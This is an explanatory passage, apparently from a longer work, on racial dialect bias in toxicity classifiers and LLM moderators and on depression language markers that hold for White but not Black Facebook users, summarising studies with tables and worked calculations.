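Whether a post is toxic is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a student graduated, which is recorded. Developers of toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive posts on social media, pay people to label thousands of posts and train a model to reproduce the labels. If those people misjudge how a group writes, the model learns the same mistake, and the labels used to test the model contain it too.

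### How classifiers came to penalise a dialect

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. To identify it in tweets, researchers often use a model by Blodgett and colleagues, who matched the locations of about 60 million tweets to census data on race and learned which words were typical of which neighbourhoods. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate how likely the tweet is to be in AAE. This estimate is only a rough proxy for the author's race, and the correlation between the two was 0.21 in one set of tweets.

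Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied this measure to two datasets that many developers had used for training. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a set of about 25,000 tweets, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in a set of about 100,000. The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its results on AAE tweets with its results on tweets in English typical of white neighbourhoods.

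| Result on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller dataset: non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger dataset: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger dataset: non-abusive tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier trained on the smaller dataset was more accurate on AAE, yet it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Since its error rate on AAE was only 5.7%, the tweets not called offensive can have made up at most 0.057/0.463 = 12% of the AAE tweets. Calling every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have been at least 88% accurate.

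Part of this correlation comes from how the tweets were sampled. The dataset's creators searched Twitter for words from a list of hate-speech terms, and some of those words are common in everyday AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that the search therefore collected too many AAE tweets, many of them containing words that annotators tended to mark as offensive.

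Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five datasets, including these two, and ran them on millions of other tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset flagged 17.3% of tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. It flagged another 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively, as hate speech. Across all five classifiers, AAE users had the higher rate in nine of eleven comparisons.

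The researchers also stratified the tweets by keyword. The n-word, spelled with a final "a", appeared in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the other users' tweets. The classifier flagged over 99% of the tweets containing it in both groups, so the word was acting as a shortcut. The b-word, which was also more common among AAE users, had nearly the same effect. But together the two words can account for only about 3 points of the 14-percentage-point gap between the groups' overall flag rates.

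Other words and features must account for the rest, though a real difference in how often the two groups post abuse might also contribute. The tweets were unlabelled, so Davidson and colleagues could not rule this out. The dialect measure could also exaggerate the gap, because it may recognise AAE partly by words that annotators consider offensive. Sap and colleagues avoided this second problem by using tweets from people who reported their own race. Their classifier still rated tweets by Black authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often.

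### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They showed 1,351 tweets to three groups of online workers. The first group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

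| Information shown | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The drops show that the labels depend on what annotators know, but not that knowing the dialect was enough to change their judgments. Both informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and saw examples that are "considered harmless in African American English", so some workers may have just followed this hint.

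Labels also depend on who the annotators are. About three quarters of the workers in this experiment were White. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### When the labels carry the confound

Biased labels can make a correct model look wrong, as the teachers' ratings did in the first section. They can also hide a biased model's errors.

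Suppose a test set has 500 tweets in AAE and 500 in standard English, and 100 tweets in each dialect are really abusive. Annotators label those 200 correctly, but they also mark 200 harmless AAE tweets as abusive.

| Result | Model that reproduces the labels | Model that detects abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the labels, AAE | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy against the labels, standard English | 100% | 100% |
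| Harmless AAE tweets flagged | 50% | 0% |
| Harmless standard English tweets flagged | 0% | 0% |

Stratified analysis gives the biased model a perfect score in both dialects. Matching tweets by label and dialect does not help, because the labels are still wrong. Confound regression cannot identify the 200 mislabelled tweets either, and it would erase any real difference between the dialects.

The false alarm rate of 46.3% in Sap and colleagues' data covers only tweets that the annotators had considered inoffensive, so it measures only the bias that the classifier added to theirs. If the annotators had also mislabelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true rate was probably higher.

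The same problem affects attempts to correct the classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing signs of AAE in its features. This substantially reduced false alarms for AAE with little loss of performance. But when the labels are biased, a small loss does not clearly show that the correction worked. In the example, a model that removed all the bias would lose 40 points of accuracy on AAE, so a model that loses almost nothing may have removed only the bias that training added.

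### The same message in two dialects

Relabelling with more context is one solution, although researchers must then decide whose judgement to trust. Another is to write the same message in two dialects and compare the model's scores. This requires no labels, because any difference in score between messages with the same meaning must come from the wording. Sap and colleagues tried this with Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in African American English (AAE), a score of 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" a score below 10%.

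Comparing a text with its African American English (AAE) version isolates the effect of dialect only if nothing else changes. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic conversion into AAE changed the meaning of a small proportion of questions. Converted text can also look unnatural. In an example from *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a passage about identity theft contains "date of buth" and "credit card deatals". If a model gives such a text a low rating, the cause may be the apparent spelling mistakes rather than the dialect.

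A useless model that gives every message a score of zero can also pass, because it treats both dialects equally. Researchers therefore also need pairs in which both messages contain the same word but only one is harmful. The HateCheck test suite includes such pairs, such as "queer" in an insult and in a sentence about fighting for queer rights. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four models in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so their difficulty was with words that a particular community had reclaimed, not with rude words in general.

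### Language models as moderators

Perspective API is being retired, and platforms are turning to large language models for moderation. Developers can give these models a written policy instead of training them on labelled tweets, but the models may have learned the same association from other text.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of short messages expressing frustration or confrontation. On average, the models labeled the African American English (AAE) version toxic 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 differed in that direction. All 19 labeled the AAE version angry more often, by an average of 15 points, and the difference was significant in nine. The conversion to AAE changed grammar and spelling, for example by dropping "is" or writing "gon'"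 for the future, but added no swear words, so offensive vocabulary cannot explain the gap.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rated the same 20 pairs. If a few of the AAE versions sounded more heated than the originals, that would have affected every model's ratings. Pairs written and checked by AAE speakers would be a stronger test.

Törnberg also found that the measured bias depends on how researchers signal race. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. But writing a personal introduction in AAE lowered the hireability rating by 31 points. An audit that only swapped names would have missed the effect of dialect. Törnberg adds that checking a model against a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal such effects, and if the human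 labels share the bias, a larger sample would not help.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, instead used labels from the communities concerned. At least five community members judged whether each of 300 posts used a slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. The researchers compared these judgements with those of eight systems based on language models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

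Across all posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, the best system reached 0.04, and nearly all the others were below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it to screen conversations with chatbots.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, whereas a system that receives only the post lacks this information. The same post may be affectionate from one person and insulting from another, so even a perfect reader who saw only the post would sometimes disagree with these labels.

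Adding definitions to the instructions helped some systems and harmed others. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not violate its policy, its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the model may have distinguished the two slightly better, although Chance and Chang describe the change as a uniform shift that did not help the model distinguish them.

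The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind current ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well two newer moderation models and three other systems could tell harmful messages from harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system did worse than a typical native speaker. They did not test AAE, but their results make it unlikely that newer moderation models have solved the underlying problem. The evidence is fairly strong that language models released up to 2025 still penalise AAE, but it is much less clear how many ordinary posts this affects.

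### Depression and the word "I"

A text model can also fail for Black users even when its labels are sound and it does not use race. Many studies have found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. The review *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* describes this link as weak but well replicated, and cites a meta-analysis suggesting that it holds equally across groups such as ages and genders.

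Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether language markers of depression also hold across races. They recruited American Facebook users who shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They then selected 434 Black and 434 White participants from this group, matched on age and gender. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

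White participants with more severe depression used "I" and similar words more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use was not linked to depression severity. In the whole sample, 23 topics expressing negative emotions were also linked to depression. For five of them, including self-criticism and worthlessness, the link appeared only among White participants.

Rai and colleagues then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on people from each group who were not in the training data. The table gives the correlations with depression severity.

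| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained and tested on White participants explained about 15% of the variation in depression, while the one trained and tested on Black participants explained less than 2%. With 434 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference. But chance could easily explain why the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (a correlation of 0.204) than on Black participants (0.126). A second pair of models, which used features from the language model BERT, showed a similar gap when each was tested on the group it was trained on, with correlations of 0.347 for White participants and 0.058 for Black participants.

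### A signal confined to one group

This stratified analysis does not reveal a racial shortcut. A model that detected only race would have a correlation of zero within both groups, but here the correlation is well above zero among White participants. In the equation from the first section, the problem is in p(y | x, a), how the target depends on the input within each group, rather than in p(a | x), how well the input reveals the group.

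The brain-imaging models described earlier failed for individuals who did not fit a sample's stereotype, but here the features carried little usable signal for a whole group, so the remedies are different. Removing information about race from the features would not help, and training on Black participants' posts did not help either.

An overall score could easily hide this. Before matching, about 79% of the eligible participants were White. If depression and the predictions each had the same average and spread in both groups, the predictions of the model trained on White participants would correlate with depression at about 0.34 in such a sample, which looks respectable. The averages may also differ between the groups. Black participants used "I" more overall, so a model that treats the word as a sign of depression could overestimate their depression, and the correlation within the group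 would not show it.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice and speech rate. The correlation could also be weaker if the questionnaire were less accurate for Black participants, but they cite earlier studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression equally well across racial groups. A narrower range of depression scores among Black participants is also unlikely to be the main cause. The formula for selective admission in the previous section implies that the spread of their scores would have to be less than a third of that among White participants to reduce the correlation from 0.392 to 0.126.

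The researchers matched the groups only on age and gender, which is not enough to support their claim that the design rules out other variables as explanations. Income, education and region may also affect how openly people write about distress on Facebook, and any of these could differ between the groups. Matching on these as well would show whether the pattern follows race or social circumstances.

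The pronoun marker can fail for other reasons. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and depression in Korean speakers with bipolar disorder. One likely reason is that Korean speakers often omit "I". Yet *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a recent review of reviews, describes greater use of first-person language as the most consistent finding about word use in people with mood disorders.

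Researchers and public health officials have been testing programs that use social media posts to look for rises in depression, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*. A program that relies on these markers could detect a rise among White users and miss an equally large one among Black users.
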